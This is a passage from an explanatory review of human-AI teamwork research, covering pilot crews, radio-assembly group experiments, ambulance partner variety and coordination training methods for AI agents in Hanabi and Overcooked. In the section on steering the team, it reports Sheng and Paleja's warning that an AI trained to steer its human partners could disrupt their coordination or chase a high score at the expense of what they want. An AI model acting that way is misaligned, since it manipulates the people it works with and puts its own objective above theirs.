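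Rank should be less of an obstacle, since software can be designed to contradict a captain without hesitation. Designers would still have to decide how long an AI should wait before objecting to something the pilot has failed to do. The objection would also have to persuade the particular pilot who hears it. The pilot, in turn, would have to be willing to challenge the AI, and CRM courses would need new exercises to teach this skill.

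Another difference is harder to address: human pilots who have never met still share experience of the job. Ana and Carla swap the flying and monitoring roles from one flight to the next, so each knows what the other's job is like and which mistakes are easy to make. They can use that knowledge in situations the procedures don't cover. A pilot has no similar experience to help predict an AI's mistakes. Foushee described an early example with much simpler automation, a series of near stalls that happened when pilots had left the guidance system in a mode that holds a set rate of climb or descent.

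The person may also become complacent even if the AI never changes. Foushee blamed mindlessness partly on equipment so reliable that "nothing ever happens". A dependable AI wingman could have the same effect on its pilot after a few hundred uneventful flights, whether or not the two had trained together.

Finally, the crew studies do not measure the drop from G to O. Airline pilots change partners all the time, so both members of a newly formed crew are used to adjusting to someone new. Working with many partners may itself make them better at adjusting, a possibility that research on ambulance crews also raises. An AI that has trained with only one pilot lacks this experience, as does a pilot who has flown with only one AI.

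## Work groups that train together and are then split up

People who train together can learn the task, how to work in a team, and what their teammates know and tend to do. Only what they learn about those teammates stops being useful when partners change. Flight crews learn all three on the same flights, so it is hard to tell which one makes familiar crews better. Psychologists have separated the three in the laboratory by training small groups and then splitting some of the groups up.

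### Building radios together

Liang, Moreland and Argote taught 90 students to assemble part of a radio (*Group Versus Individual Training and Group Performance*, 1995). *Training People to Work in Groups* (Moreland, Argote and Krishnan, 1998) describes the experiment in detail, along with two follow-ups.

The students had to build a radio by inserting dozens of components into a circuit board and wiring them together. After a 15-minute demonstration, they practised for up to half an hour. Half practised in groups of three that shared one radio, and half practised alone. A week later, everyone worked in groups of three. Each group wrote down what it remembered of the procedure and then built a radio without notes.

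Groups that had trained together remembered more and made about 60% fewer assembly errors, though they were no faster. The researchers attribute the improvement to transactive memory, in which group members hold different knowledge and know who knows what. For example, if Ana remembers where the components go and Ben remembers how to wire them, each can rely on the other, as long as they both know who remembers what.

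Two judges watched videos of the groups building the radios and looked for signs of transactive memory, meaning that members remembered different parts of the task, worked together smoothly and trusted one another's knowledge. These signs were stronger in groups that had trained together. Once the researchers took the signs into account, the type of training no longer had a significant effect on errors. This is weaker evidence for the role of transactive memory than it sounds, because the judges rated the groups on the same task, and a group that makes few mistakes will look smooth and trusting whatever the reason for its success.

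In another of the experiments, which gave better evidence, Moreland and colleagues trained 78 students, together or apart, and a week later asked them to describe and rate their groupmates' skills at building radios. Each student then unexpectedly had to build a radio alone, so that the researchers could check the ratings. Students who had trained together described one another in more detail, agreed with one another more and were more accurate. Working alone, they built slightly worse radios than the other students did, but the difference was not significant. They had apparently learned almost as much about the task, despite sharing a practice radio with two other people.

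### Splitting up the groups

The original experiment has a confound. Students who had trained alone were tested in newly formed groups, so they may have done worse simply because they were among strangers. Students who had trained together may also have learned strategies that would help in any group, such as agreeing at the start on who does what.

Moreland and colleagues tested both possibilities with 186 students and four kinds of preparation.

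| Practice with the radio | Group at the test | What the members had in common |
|---|---|---|
| Together | Same group | Practice in a group, and knowledge of one another's skills |
| Together | New group | Practice in a group, but with other people |
| Alone, then a team-building exercise | Same group as in the exercise | Acquaintance, but no knowledge of one another's skills with radios |
| Alone | New group | Knowledge of the task only |

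In the team-building exercise, the members wrote a quiz for selecting student mentors. This made them feel as much like a group as those who had trained together, but they built radios no better than students who had trained alone and had no exercise. Students who had trained together and then changed groups did no better either. The groups that trained together and stayed together made about half as many errors as the others, so their advantage came from knowing the particular people they worked with.

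In the break-even formula, the groups that stayed together give D, those that changed members give O, and those that trained alone come closest to giving G. D was clearly better than O and G, which were about the same. Joint training is therefore worthwhile here even if the trained partners are rarely present, as long as it costs no more than separate training. For the AI agents in the lever game, by contrast, O was far below G.

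One reason for the difference is probably that a radio has only one correct wiring. Two people from different groups may each expect the other to remember a step, but they won't have learned incompatible ways of doing it. They can also talk to each other. The experiment also had only about 15 groups of each kind, so it could have missed a moderate loss.

Everyone lost both groupmates within a week, a more drastic change than happens in most workplaces. Moreland and colleagues cite data showing that fewer than 2% of American manufacturing workers left their jobs in an average month between 1948 and 1981. At 2% a month, a group of three has roughly an even chance of keeping all its members for a year.

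Moreland and colleagues conclude that general training in teamwork is unlikely to succeed, because what people learn in one group does not transfer to another. That goes further than their evidence, since the students only spent half an hour building a radio together and were taught nothing about how to cooperate. *The effects of team-skills training on transactive memory and performance* describes a more direct test, in which eight of 16 three-person teams took a general course in skills such as problem-solving before learning a complex joint task. The results favoured the teams that took the course. However, teammates who take a course together may also get to know each other, so a full test would have to reshuffle the teams afterwards.

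### Telling people about one another

If training together helps because people learn who is good at what, there may be easier ways to teach them this. In *Exploring the Performance Benefits of Group Training*, Moreland and Myaskovsky (2000) trained people apart and then told them about one another's skills at building radios. These groups did about as well as groups that had trained together.

So the groups needed the information they would get from practising together, not the practice itself, and someone who had watched each person work could provide it instead. A developer could do the same for a person and an AI by testing each separately, then telling the person what the AI does badly and giving the AI a profile of the person. If either partner changed, the developer would only have to replace that partner's description. This fits with Bowers and colleagues' finding that people who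 read a document about an AI teammate scored about as well as people who had practised with it.

The approach is limited because some of what partners learn about each other, unlike who remembers the wiring, is hard to write down. The people who moved a ring along a bent wire learned how their partner's hands would move, and they had to develop that coordination again with a new partner.

Argote and Ren (2012), in *Transactive Memory Systems*, explain why this kind of knowledge is hard to transfer to another team. For example, a market research team might have one member who writes the questions and another who chooses the sample. If the question writer moves to a team that expects its question writer to handle sampling too, she will be less effective there, although her skills have not changed.

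Argote and Ren also cite research on surgeons who performed the same operation at several hospitals and whose results differed dramatically from one hospital to another. One possible reason is that knowing one set of colleagues doesn't help a surgeon work with another, though hospitals also differ in their equipment and patients.

Knowing one's partners may help more when the same team takes on a new task than when its members join new teams. Lewis, Lange and Gillis (2005), in *Transactive Memory Systems, Learning, and Learning Transfer*, found that groups that had an established transactive memory and had done two related tasks were more likely to understand the principles behind both.

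### Replacing one member

Most teams lose one person at a time and replace them with someone who already knows the job. Bedwell (2019), in *Adaptive Team Performance*, studied this with 60 teams of students in a simulated hospital waiting room. Each member received different information about the patients, and the team had five minutes to pool it and sort the patients by urgency. The teams did this twice. Between rounds, 15 three-person teams exchanged a member for an experienced one from another team, and 15 kept the same members.

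The unchanged teams improved by an average of 1.87 points and the teams with a replacement by 0.13. After adjustment for other differences between the teams, this gap was significant on a one-tailed test (p = 0.04), which counts only differences in the predicted direction, but not on the usual two-tailed test (p = 0.09). The teams with a replacement had also started 0.67 points higher, and teams with high first scores tended to improve less in this experiment. In the second round, the teams with a replacement scored 1.07 points lower than the unchanged teams.

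Bedwell expected the unchanged teams to do better because their members would have more similar ideas about the task, their roles and one another. But the two kinds of team did not differ significantly on the main measures of agreement. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that a competent replacement slows a team down, but it doesn't explain why.

Another 15 teams of three lost a member and got no replacement. They improved by 1.40 points, compared with 0.67 for pairs that had worked as pairs from the start, but the difference was not significant. Fitting in a new person may hurt a team's performance more than dividing up the work of someone who has left, but groups of 15 teams are too small to establish this.

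### Familiar teams at work

Outside the laboratory, researchers usually measure team familiarity by counting how often the members have worked together. *Learning from Many* (Akşin, Deo and colleagues, 2020) cites studies in which surgical teams with more shared experience finished operations sooner. *Learning Across Hierarchies and Boundaries*, a study of a hospital emergency department, cites research in which software teams with greater familiarity had fewer defects and kept to their schedules better.

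Such findings have led to advice that managers keep teams together when they can. But managers may already keep together the teams that work well, so good performance could lead to familiarity as well as result from it. The studies also tend to leave out what people could have learned from other colleagues in the meantime.

### Ambulance crews with many partners

Akşin and colleagues set out to measure both effects at once. They used records of 5,773 patient transports by the London Ambulance Service in 2011, involving 81 new recruits and 702 senior paramedics. Crews usually have two people, and senior paramedics mostly have a permanent partner. Recruits spend their first two years filling gaps in the schedule, so their partners depend on who is on leave. The schedulers assigned partners for administrative convenience and did not see how well the recruits performed, which makes the arrangement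 close to a natural experiment.

As a result, recruits had very different histories. One worked with 14 partners but made 76% of her transports with the same person. Another had 34 partners and made no more than 20% of his or her transports with any one of them. To measure partner exposure, Akşin and colleagues used an index of concentration:

$$\text{HHI} = \sum_p \left(\frac{n_p}{n}\right)^2$$

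Here $n$ is the number of transports the recruit has made so far and $n_p$ is the number made with partner $p$. A lower index means more exposure. It is 1 for a recruit who has had only one partner, 0.5 for one who has divided the work equally between two, and 0.1 for one who has divided it equally among ten.

The researchers looked at two parts of the job, one less standardized than the other. Picking up a patient takes about 30 minutes and has few fixed procedures. In one day, they saw crews carry a 90-year-old man downstairs while calming his daughter, and work out how to move a patient who was stuck in a motel room. Handing the patient over at the hospital takes about 16 minutes and follows a standard form and checklist.

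Crews were faster at pick-up if the recruit had worked with a wider range of partners. The estimated difference between the two ends of the partner-variety index (0 and 1) was 5.3 minutes (p = 0.009). Each earlier transport together also saved a crew about 0.84 seconds (p = 0.023). If both effects continued at the same rate, a permanent pair would need almost 380 transports together to make up for the lack of variety. The most that any recruit made with one partner in the first year was 248.

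At handover, variety had no significant effect on recruits as a whole. It helped those with more than 157 transports behind them, about four months' work for a typical recruit, and for them the estimated difference between the least and most variety was 3.8 minutes. Akşin and colleagues suggest that people depart from a standard procedure only when they are confident they know a better way, which takes experience. In a further analysis, most of the benefit of variety appeared to come during busy shifts. Familiarity saved about half a second per shared transport, but this was not quite significant (p = 0.087).

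Akşin and colleagues then used these estimates to predict how long the same transports would have taken under two hypothetical schedules. In one, each recruit keeps the same partner from the start. In the other, recruits rotate among all the senior paramedics at their station.

| Average minutes | Pick-up | Handover | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One permanent partner (predicted) | 33.2 | 17.2 | 50.4 |
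| Actual schedule in 2011 | 30.5 | 16.5 | 47.0 |
| As many partners as possible (predicted) | 29.5 | 16.2 | 45.7 |

The schedule with varied partners performs about 9.2% better than the one with permanent partners. When the researchers left partner exposure out of the calculation, permanent partners appeared almost two minutes faster. The advice managers got from earlier studies that considered only familiarity may have been wrong for the same reason.

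However, the 9.2% is a prediction, and no ambulance service has tried either schedule. Most of the gap comes from the poor performance predicted for permanent partners. Compared with what the service actually did, maximum variety would save only 1.3 minutes, or about 3%. The average recruit had an index of 0.30, so an index of 1 is far outside most of the data.

The prediction is also less certain than the paper's confidence interval implies. The paper gives a 95% interval of 3.66 to 3.77 minutes for the difference at pick-up, but this can't include the uncertainty about the effect of variety, which has a standard error of about two minutes. With that uncertainty included, the difference could be anywhere from roughly zero to nearly eight minutes. When the researchers replaced the index with a simple count of partners, the benefit was only marginally significant. They also measured only speed,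 and a faster crew does not necessarily give better care.

It is also unclear what the recruits gained from variety. Akşin and colleagues believe that the recruits learned more about the task by seeing several ways of doing the job and adopting the best ones. Frequent changes might also have taught them a general teamwork skill, adjusting to a new partner. Either explanation fits the stronger effect at pick-up, where crews have to improvise more. Researchers could test the two explanations by pairing recruits with partners who all use the same methods. If recruits with more partners still did better, that would suggest they had become better at adjusting.

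If training with varied partners helps mainly because they teach techniques, an AI could learn those from recordings of many skilled people and still do the rest of its training with one person. If it helps because the AI gets practice at adjusting to different partners, the AI would have to train with many partners itself.

### When the partners do different jobs

Experience with more partners had less consistent benefits in emergency departments. Akşin and colleagues note that Kim and colleagues (2019) found only limited benefits there. *Learning Across Hierarchies and Boundaries* examines 111,491 visits to one American emergency department and finds that the effect depends on who the partners are.

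Every patient had an attending physician, who made the decisions, and a nurse. About two-thirds of patients also had a resident, a doctor still in training. The department did not try to match particular doctors with particular nurses, and patients went to the teams in rotation. The researchers measured the time from a patient's arrival to the decision to admit or discharge them, which averaged 198 minutes.

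Familiarity between the attending and the nurse helped. Each additional case they had shared in the past month was associated with a 0.26% shorter time, so ten more cases would save about five minutes. Familiarity with the resident made no significant difference. The time was about 2% shorter if the resident had worked with ten more nurses in the past month, but about 3% longer if the resident had worked with ten more attendings. In teams without a resident, patients generally waited longer if the nurse had worked with more attendings.

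The paper's explanation is that residents learn from nurses at the bedside, where they can ask questions and get help with practical skills. Each attending practises differently, and residents who have to carry out attendings' decisions have little freedom to combine their approaches. The slowdown from exposure to more attendings was smaller in cases with laboratory tests or scans, which follow a more regular course.

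The ambulance recruits, by contrast, learned from people who did the same job. An AI wingman is closer to the resident, since it carries out the decisions of whoever is in command. Practice with many pilots might give it a broad range of techniques or expose it to personal styles that don't combine well. The hospital results are a reason to test this instead of assuming that more partners are always better.

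### Teams that stay together for years

The ambulance and hospital studies cover relationships of months or a few years at most. Akşin and colleagues summarise two studies of longer partnerships. Katz (1982) found that research and development teams performed worse once their members had been together for more than about three and a half years on average. Members talked less to one another and had less contact with outside sources of knowledge. Berman and colleagues (2002) found a similar decline in professional basketball teams with long shared experience. They attribute it to "knowledge ossification", in which a team's shared know-how deteriorates because the team gets no new ideas from outside.

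Neither study assigned teams to stay together, so the results may have other causes. A research team that has been together for years may be working on an ageing project, and a basketball team that has kept its players has older players. The results also don't show how long a person and an AI should work together, since the pair might meet more situations in a month than a research team does in a year.

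If the decline comes from a lack of outside ideas, a team may be able to avoid it without breaking up. Akşin and colleagues describe an experiment by Gruenfeld and colleagues (2000) in which one member of an essay-writing group spent time in other groups and then came back. Afterward, the members who had stayed behind produced significantly more ideas. A pilot could likewise fly with other aircraft occasionally and then return to the usual one.

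## Training an AI for partners it has never met

Developers can simulate practice partners, so an AI can train with many of them before it works with a person. Like preparing people, this training is meant to raise G in the break-even formula, which leaves less for co-training to add.

### Relabelling the partner

Two robots that meet head-on in a corridor can each swerve left, swerve right or slow down. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* uses a similar example to illustrate a problem with self-play. Each pair settles on left or right by chance in training, so robots from different pairs crash half the time. With invented scores of 1 for passing at full speed, 0.8 for slowing down and 0 for crashing, they average 0.5, although slowing down would have earned them 0.8.

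Other-Play, the method that Hu and colleagues introduced in 2020, builds this risk into training. It looks for the policies

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\ J\big(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is a pair of policies, $\pi^1$ for one agent and $\pi^2$ for its partner, and $J$ is the average score when two policies play together. $\Phi$ is the set of the game's symmetries, which are ways of relabelling its situations and actions that leave the rules and rewards unchanged. The method draws one relabelling $\phi$ from $\Phi$, each equally likely, and applies it to the partner's policy to get $\phi(\pi^2)$. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over these draws, and $\arg\max$ selects the pair of policies with the highest average. Ordinary self-play maximises $J(\pi^1, \pi^2)$, with no relabelling.

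The corridor has two relabellings, one that leaves everything as it is and one that swaps left and right. Robots that always swerve left earn 1 under the first and 0 under the second, for an average of 0.5. Slowing down earns 0.8 under both, so Other-Play selects it, as it selects the odd lever in the lever game.

The rules of Hanabi treat the five colours alike, so the colours can be relabelled in 120 ways. In each training game, a method called Other-Play shows each agent the colours through its own random relabelling. The agents therefore cannot agree that red means "discard your first card", because a hint that one gives as red may reach the other as blue. Adding Other-Play to the basic learning algorithm raised agents' average score with partners from other training runs from 2.52 to 15.32. For agents that also learned to predict whether their own cards were playable, the average rose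 from 17.65 to 22.07. Agents' scores with their training partners stayed at about 24.

In their test with the board game club, Hu and colleagues gave each shuffled deck to two people, one playing with the Other-Play agent and one with the self-play agent. The Other-Play agent's team scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks and lower on 3 (p = 0.004). But 45% of the Other-Play agent's games ended early because the team made a third mistake.

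Relabelling colours removes only the conventions that depend on particular colours. One Other-Play agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which works under all 120 relabellings. Two training runs can therefore settle on conventions that are equally good by Other-Play's own standard but incompatible with each other. *A New Formalism* proves that this can happen, contrary to Hu and colleagues' argument that Other-Play is the best method two strangers could both adopt. This incompatibility may be why the basic Hanabi agents still lost about 8 points with partners from other runs. A shared tie-breaking rule would fix the problem, but everyone would have to adopt it beforehand, and Other-Play was supposed to make such agreements unnecessary.

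Other-Play also needs someone to specify the task's symmetries. Li and colleagues point out that the method may reduce to ordinary self-play if a task has no symmetries or nobody knows what they are. A real flight probably has few exact symmetries, since wind and terrain make left different from right.

The theory behind Other-Play also assumes that the partner was trained the same way. In the lever game, an Other-Play agent scores nothing when paired with a self-play agent, because the self-play agent never pulls the odd lever. People haven't been trained by either method, so only tests with people can show whether Other-Play works well with them.

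### Practising with many partners

Population methods don't need symmetries. They prepare an AI for strangers by giving it many partners to practise with. Fictitious Co-Play, which dates from 2021, is the model for many later versions:

1. Several agents train by self-play from different random starting points, so they form different conventions.
2. The developer saves a copy of each agent early in training, partway through and at the end. The early copies are clumsy, like beginners.
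3. A new agent trains with the saved copies, drawn at random. The copies no longer learn, so the new agent has to do all the adjusting.

*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared seven training methods in Overcooked. Its version of Fictitious Co-Play used ten starting points and three copies of each agent, for a total of 30 partners.

Separate self-play runs may still produce similar agents. Maximum Entropy Population training (MEP) addresses this by giving an agent extra reward for actions that the rest of the population would rarely take in the same situation. E3T is a simpler method that uses no population. It trains the agent with a copy of itself that makes random moves part of the time, 30% in Kang and colleagues' version.

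Generative methods create simulated partners without training each one separately. GAMMA trains a network on recorded games to summarise a partner's style as a short list of numbers and to reproduce the style from that list. New lists produce new partners. Their variety depends on the recordings, so they will probably not include a style unlike any recorded one.

An agent can do well on average and still fail with some partners. Li and colleagues' method, COLE, addresses this by giving the agent more practice with the partners that are hardest to work with. In their experiment, 130 people each compared a COLE agent with one other agent in Overcooked and generally preferred COLE. Training a population of agents does not help in every game, however. When Hu and colleagues tried it for Hanabi in 2020, the agents failed with partners they had not trained with.

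### Changing the task

Environment methods change the task so often that fixed routines stop working. For example, a cook that always walks clockwise around the counter will have trouble in a kitchen where the counter touches the wall. Cross-Environment Cooperation (CEC) trains an agent by self-play in a series of computer-generated kitchens.

One formula covers both approaches:

$$\max_{\pi_c}\ \mathbb{E}_{m\sim\mathcal{M},\ \pi_p\sim\mathcal{P}}\big[S(\pi_c,\pi_p;m)\big]$$

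Here $\pi_c$ is the policy of the agent in training, $\pi_p$ is a partner drawn from the population $\mathcal{P}$, $m$ is a version of the task drawn from the collection $\mathcal{M}$, and $S$ is the pair's average score. Population methods keep $m$ fixed and vary the partner, while CEC varies $m$ and pairs the agent with a copy of itself.

Zhang and colleagues found that varying the kitchen alone still left agents with private habits. Their method, Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP), varies both the kitchen and the partner. Several agents first train by self-play in changing kitchens. A new agent then trains in changing kitchens with frozen copies of those agents, saved at different stages of their training. It also has to predict what the kitchen will look like after the next move, which it can do well only by anticipating its partner. In the game where two players must meet at the same goal,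 CEC, which varies only the environment, scored about half as much as CECP when both the partner and the goal positions were new.

Kang and colleagues' own method, state blocking, gets a similar effect without building new kitchens. A training partner loses points for entering or approaching a chosen state, such as standing at a certain spot with an onion:

$$\tilde{R} = R - \alpha \quad \text{if the next state is blocked, and } \tilde{R} = R \text{ otherwise}$$

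$R$ is the usual reward and $\alpha$ is the size of the penalty. In practice, the penalty also grows as the partner gets close to the blocked state. The partner has to find another way to do the job, and which way it finds depends on which state is blocked. Blocking the only place to pick up a plate would make the partner perform very badly, so the method gradually stops choosing states that hurt the partner's performance too much. The agent in training plays some games with these partners and others with copies of itself, and it never learns which state is blocked.

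The benefit was largest in a game where four agents must each reach a different goal. There are 24 ways to divide up the goals, and each self-play team learned one. Self-play agents scored 990 points with the partners they trained with but only 77 with partners from other runs. Fictitious Co-Play agents scored 236 with partners from other runs, and state-blocking agents scored 957. In the Counter Circuit kitchen, the state-blocking agent scored 168 with partners from other runs. Removing the blocked partners from training cut that score to 38, and removing the copies cut it to 69, so the agent needed both.

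### Steering the team

An agent that can work with anyone may simply adapt to a partner's poor way of working. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (Sheng and Paleja, 2026) proposes influence-based team steering, a method that tries to improve how the partner works. It begins by training agents together in teams. An agent receives a bonus when its move makes a teammate more likely to follow up with an important action, as when one cook puts a plate where another can reach it. A second bonus keeps the teams different from one another.

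A network then learns to recognise from recent play which of these teams the current one resembles. If $p(m)$ is the estimated probability that it resembles team $m$, and $S(m)$ is that team's score on a scale from 0 to 1, the current play has a quality of

$$Q = \sum_m p(m)\,S(m)$$

If the play looks 80% like a team that scores 0.5 and 20% like one that scores 0.9, $Q$ is 0.58. If it later looks equally like both, $Q$ rises to 0.70. The final agent trains with the stored teams and earns a bonus when $Q$ rises, so it learns to lead its partners toward ways of working that have scored well.

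An AI that steers its human teammates poses a risk that one that fits in with them does not. Sheng and Paleja warn that it could disrupt the humans' coordination with each other, or pursue a high task score at the expense of what they want.

### Tests with people in 2026

All three of these methods have had a test with people in Overcooked.

| | Zhang and colleagues | Kang and colleagues | Sheng and Paleja |
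|---|---|---|---|
| Method | CECP | State blocking | Influence-based steering |
| People | 73 | 40 | 30: ten playing alone with an AI, and ten pairs with an AI |
| Kitchens per person | One of two | Five | Three |
| Play with each kind of AI | One game of 200 moves | Five 60-second games | Three games of up to 400 moves, about 3 to 6 minutes each |
| Rival agents | Fictitious Co-Play, MEP, CoMeDi, PACE, CEC | Self-play, Fictitious Co-Play, MEP, E3T, GAMMA, CEC | MEP, GAMMA |

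(CoMeDi is the method that Sarkar and colleagues proposed in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*.)

In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, people scored significantly higher with CECP than with any of the five rivals. They also rated it more adaptable and less frustrating, and thought it got in their way less. All the rivals except CEC had trained in the kitchen used for the test, which was new to CECP.

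More varied partners can't fully explain CECP's success, because its training population was the least varied on average. Zhang and colleagues measured how differently the members of each population acted in the same situation. CECP's index was 0.299, compared with 0.309 for Fictitious Co-Play, 0.336 for MEP and 0.429 for CoMeDi. The changing kitchens and the prediction task probably contributed more, though the experiment with people did not test them separately.

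State blocking scored highest in all five kitchens in Kang and colleagues' experiment (p < 0.001). It also had the fewest collisions per soup delivered and the best ratings for teamwork. However, the researchers tuned its settings for each kitchen, which may have given it an advantage over the other methods.

Their records also make it possible to compare how agents do with unfamiliar AI partners and with people. The first row below shows the average of the published scores for the five kitchens. Kang and colleagues do not report the number of deliveries for CEC.

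| | Self-play | Fictitious Co-Play | MEP | E3T | GAMMA | State blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with AI partners from other runs | 154 | 224 | 108 | 126 | 153 | 279 |
| Soups delivered per game with people | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 2.9 |

In the table, state blocking came first with both AI partners and people, but the other methods ranked differently with each. E3T did much worse than Fictitious Co-Play with AI partners but delivered almost twice as many soups as it did with people, probably because E3T's training partner keeps making random moves, much as a person new to the game makes mistakes. Developers who choose a method by cross-play between AI agents could therefore pick the wrong one for people. State blocking delivered more than twice as many soups as self-play but only about 12% more than E3T.

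Sheng and Paleja's results are more mixed. They made 12 comparisons, one for each rival in each kitchen and team size, and steering was significantly better in four. In a kitchen where ingredients must pass along a chain, people playing alone with the AI averaged 251.4 points with steering, 217.0 with MEP (p = 0.039) and 173.7 with GAMMA (p = 0.0039). In a kitchen where no cook can make a soup alone, pairs of people playing with an AI averaged 479.1 with steering, 435.1 with MEP and 423.0 with GAMMA (p = 0.035 for both). With only ten teams of each size, they could have missed moderate differences in the other kitchens.

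Before that experiment, Sheng and Paleja tested the agents in simulation. In a two-cook kitchen where one cook has onions close to the pot, plain self-play scored highest, with 800.9 points to steering's 775.7. When two workers hardly need each other, these methods have little to improve, and the same should apply to co-training.

### When people dislike a compatible partner

In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), Siu, Peña and colleagues tested whether people would also like playing with an agent built to work with strangers. They compared the Other-Play agent with SmartBot, which follows hand-written rules. After a warm-up game, 29 people played three games with each agent without knowing which was which. About half played with Other-Play first.

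The researchers expected Other-Play, the learned agent, to score higher than SmartBot and be more popular. The scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.709), and people clearly preferred SmartBot on nearly every measure, including trust and teamwork. According to MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?*, participants found Other-Play unpredictable and unreliable, and felt negatively about it even when the team scored well.

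An agent can be compatible with its partner without being predictable, because a team can score well when only one side predicts the other. An agent trained for strangers learns to cope with whatever its partner does. The Other-Play objective rewards it for being easy to follow only where a misunderstanding would lower the score, so a person may reach a decent score without ever knowing what the agent will do next.

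Siu and colleagues also distinguish predictability (matching what a partner expects) from legibility (making one's intentions clear). Research on robot movement suggests the two can conflict. A robot arm reaching for the left of two bottles shows its goal sooner if it swings wide to the left, but most people would expect it to reach straight for the bottle. In Hanabi, an agent whose hints are hard to interpret leaves its partner guessing on almost every turn.

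SmartBot's rules include some conventions that people commonly use, which probably helped it. People who rated themselves as more experienced at Hanabi scored higher with SmartBot (r = 0.25, p = 0.002). The correlation for Other-Play was weaker and not significant (r = 0.19, p = 0.087). The two correlations are too close to show a real difference between the agents, but they fit the idea that people could apply what they already knew when playing with SmartBot.

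Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) later ran a larger experiment for *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, in which 241 people played four games each with two of eight Hanabi agents. Participants rated the teamwork, including trust, predictability and how well each side understood the other. Excluding an agent that played at random, the team's score correlated only weakly with these ratings (r = 0.20), accounting for about 4% of the variation. An agent's average score with unfamiliar AI agents did not correlate significantly with the ratings (r = 0.05).

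Moves that looked foolish mattered more. People could press a button to mark a partner's move as questionable. Of the presses that came after the AI played a card, 43% were for cards that the AI's information already showed to be unplayable. Across agents, a one-percentage-point rise in how often an agent discarded a card that its information showed to be playable was associated with a 9-point drop in its rating, on a scale that Siu and colleagues describe as running from 0 to 35. The exact figure is uncertain because it comes from a handful of agents that almost never did this.

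An odd-looking move may also have a good reason that the partner can't see. Siu and colleagues recall a move by the Go program AlphaGo that observers first took for a mistake but that later won the game. They suggest either training an AI teammate to avoid such moves or explaining them to its partners beforehand.

The 2025 results soften the 2021 conclusion in two ways. First, participants rated SmartBot and Other-Play similarly, so the strong preference for SmartBot in 2021 may depend on who is playing. Most participants in that earlier study considered themselves experienced. Second, agents trained by a method called off-belief learning were among the most popular, so people do not dislike learned agents as such. Like the five levels of Hanabi agents described earlier, these agents build up from the literal meaning of hints, which leaves little room for private codes.

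In the Overcooked experiments of 2026, by contrast, the agents with the best scores also had good ratings. Both players can see the whole kitchen and watch where the other is going, so people may mind less when the AI is hard to predict. But predictability and trust were still problems. When Sheng and Paleja's participants worked in teams of three, they rated their human teammate above every AI and trusted that teammate more than even the highest-scoring agent.

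Co-training might therefore make an AI feel more predictable to its partner, even if it doesn't raise the score. Training with one person could reward the AI for moves that person understands. A general AI could also become easier to predict with time. In the 2021 experiment, scores rose significantly from the first set of games to the second (p = 0.009), probably because people were learning.

### The comparison with co-training

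All these experiments measure versions of G. They do not measure D, because none includes an AI that trained with the participant. Only one of the three tests from 2026 even compared against a self-play agent, the usual example of a brittle agent. Beating such an agent shows that an AI with private conventions is a poor partner for strangers, but not how well the same AI would have done with a partner who shared those conventions.

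Whether co-training is worthwhile depends heavily on the missing number, which is how many soups people would deliver with an AI trained with each of them. In Kang and colleagues' results, people delivered 1.2 soups with the self-play agent, which can serve as a rough value for O, and 2.9 with state blocking, which can serve as G. If the missing number is 3.5, co-training is worthwhile when the trained partner is present more than 74% of the time. If it is 5, the threshold falls to 45%, and if it is 2.9 or less, co-training has no benefit. Self-play is an imperfect stand-in for O because an AI trained with somebody else would have encountered human mistakes. If O is higher as a result, the first two thresholds would be lower.

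The sessions are also too short for a pair to form many habits. In Kang and colleagues' study, participants spent five minutes with each kind of agent, one minute in each kitchen. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), 94 people played two rounds of Hanabi with each of three partners: another person, a rule-based agent and a learned agent. The learned agent had trained with the rule-based agent, not with the participants.

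*Reinforcement Learning On Human Decision Models For Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates*, a 2021 paper, describes a Hanabi agent trained for one particular person, the paper's author. The agent practised with a model of the author's decisions. It began by imitating the author, then tried variations and found a style that complemented the author's play and scored higher with the model. Co-training is meant to produce this kind of gain. But a model of a person can lack the person's rarer habits, and one person is too few to estimate D.

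A fair version of the partner-swap experiment described earlier would start every participant with the same general AI, then continue training it with some participants and leave it unchanged for the rest. The experiment would run for weeks and include a questionnaire on predictability alongside the score. Developers can combine general training with training alongside a specific person, so the experiment should measure how much that person's sessions add to the best general AI available.

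## Learning a new partner's habits during the work

An AI can learn a job with many simulated partners, using the methods in the previous section, and then adjust to the person it works with. This is still a form of co-training, but what the AI learns about that person is a small addition to its general skill, and it can drop or replace that addition when somebody else takes over.

In the break-even formula, an AI's ability to adjust quickly to a new partner mainly raises O, people's score with an AI trained with someone else. If an AI needs three flights to get used to a new pilot, O is low for those flights and then climbs toward D. If O averages as much as G over their whole time together, having trained with the wrong person does no harm.

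### Working out what kind of partner this is

In 2010, Peter Stone and colleagues posed the problem of ad hoc teamwork, which means joining unfamiliar teammates without prior agreement. Similarly, a substitute in a football match already knows how to pass and shoot but has to learn during the game how her teammates like to play. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) divides the problem into predicting what the partner will do and choosing the action that helps.

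One way to predict a partner is to assume that partners come in a few types. The AI starts with a probability for each type. After each move, it multiplies that probability by the chance that a partner of this type would have made the move, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{type}\mid\text{moves}) = \frac{P(\text{type})\,P(\text{moves}\mid\text{type})}{\sum_{\text{types}} P(\text{type})\,P(\text{moves}\mid\text{type})}$$

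Suppose there are two types of pilot. When an obstacle appears ahead, the first type turns left with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.3. The AI initially considers the two types equally likely, then sees its pilot turn left twice and then right. Multiplying each type's initial probability by the probability of those turns gives 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.064 for the first type and 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.0315 for the second. The probability that the pilot is the first type is therefore 0.064/0.0955, or about 0.67, down from 0.88 after the two left turns. The AI now expects another left turn with probability 0.67 × 0.8 + 0.33 × 0.3, or about 0.64.

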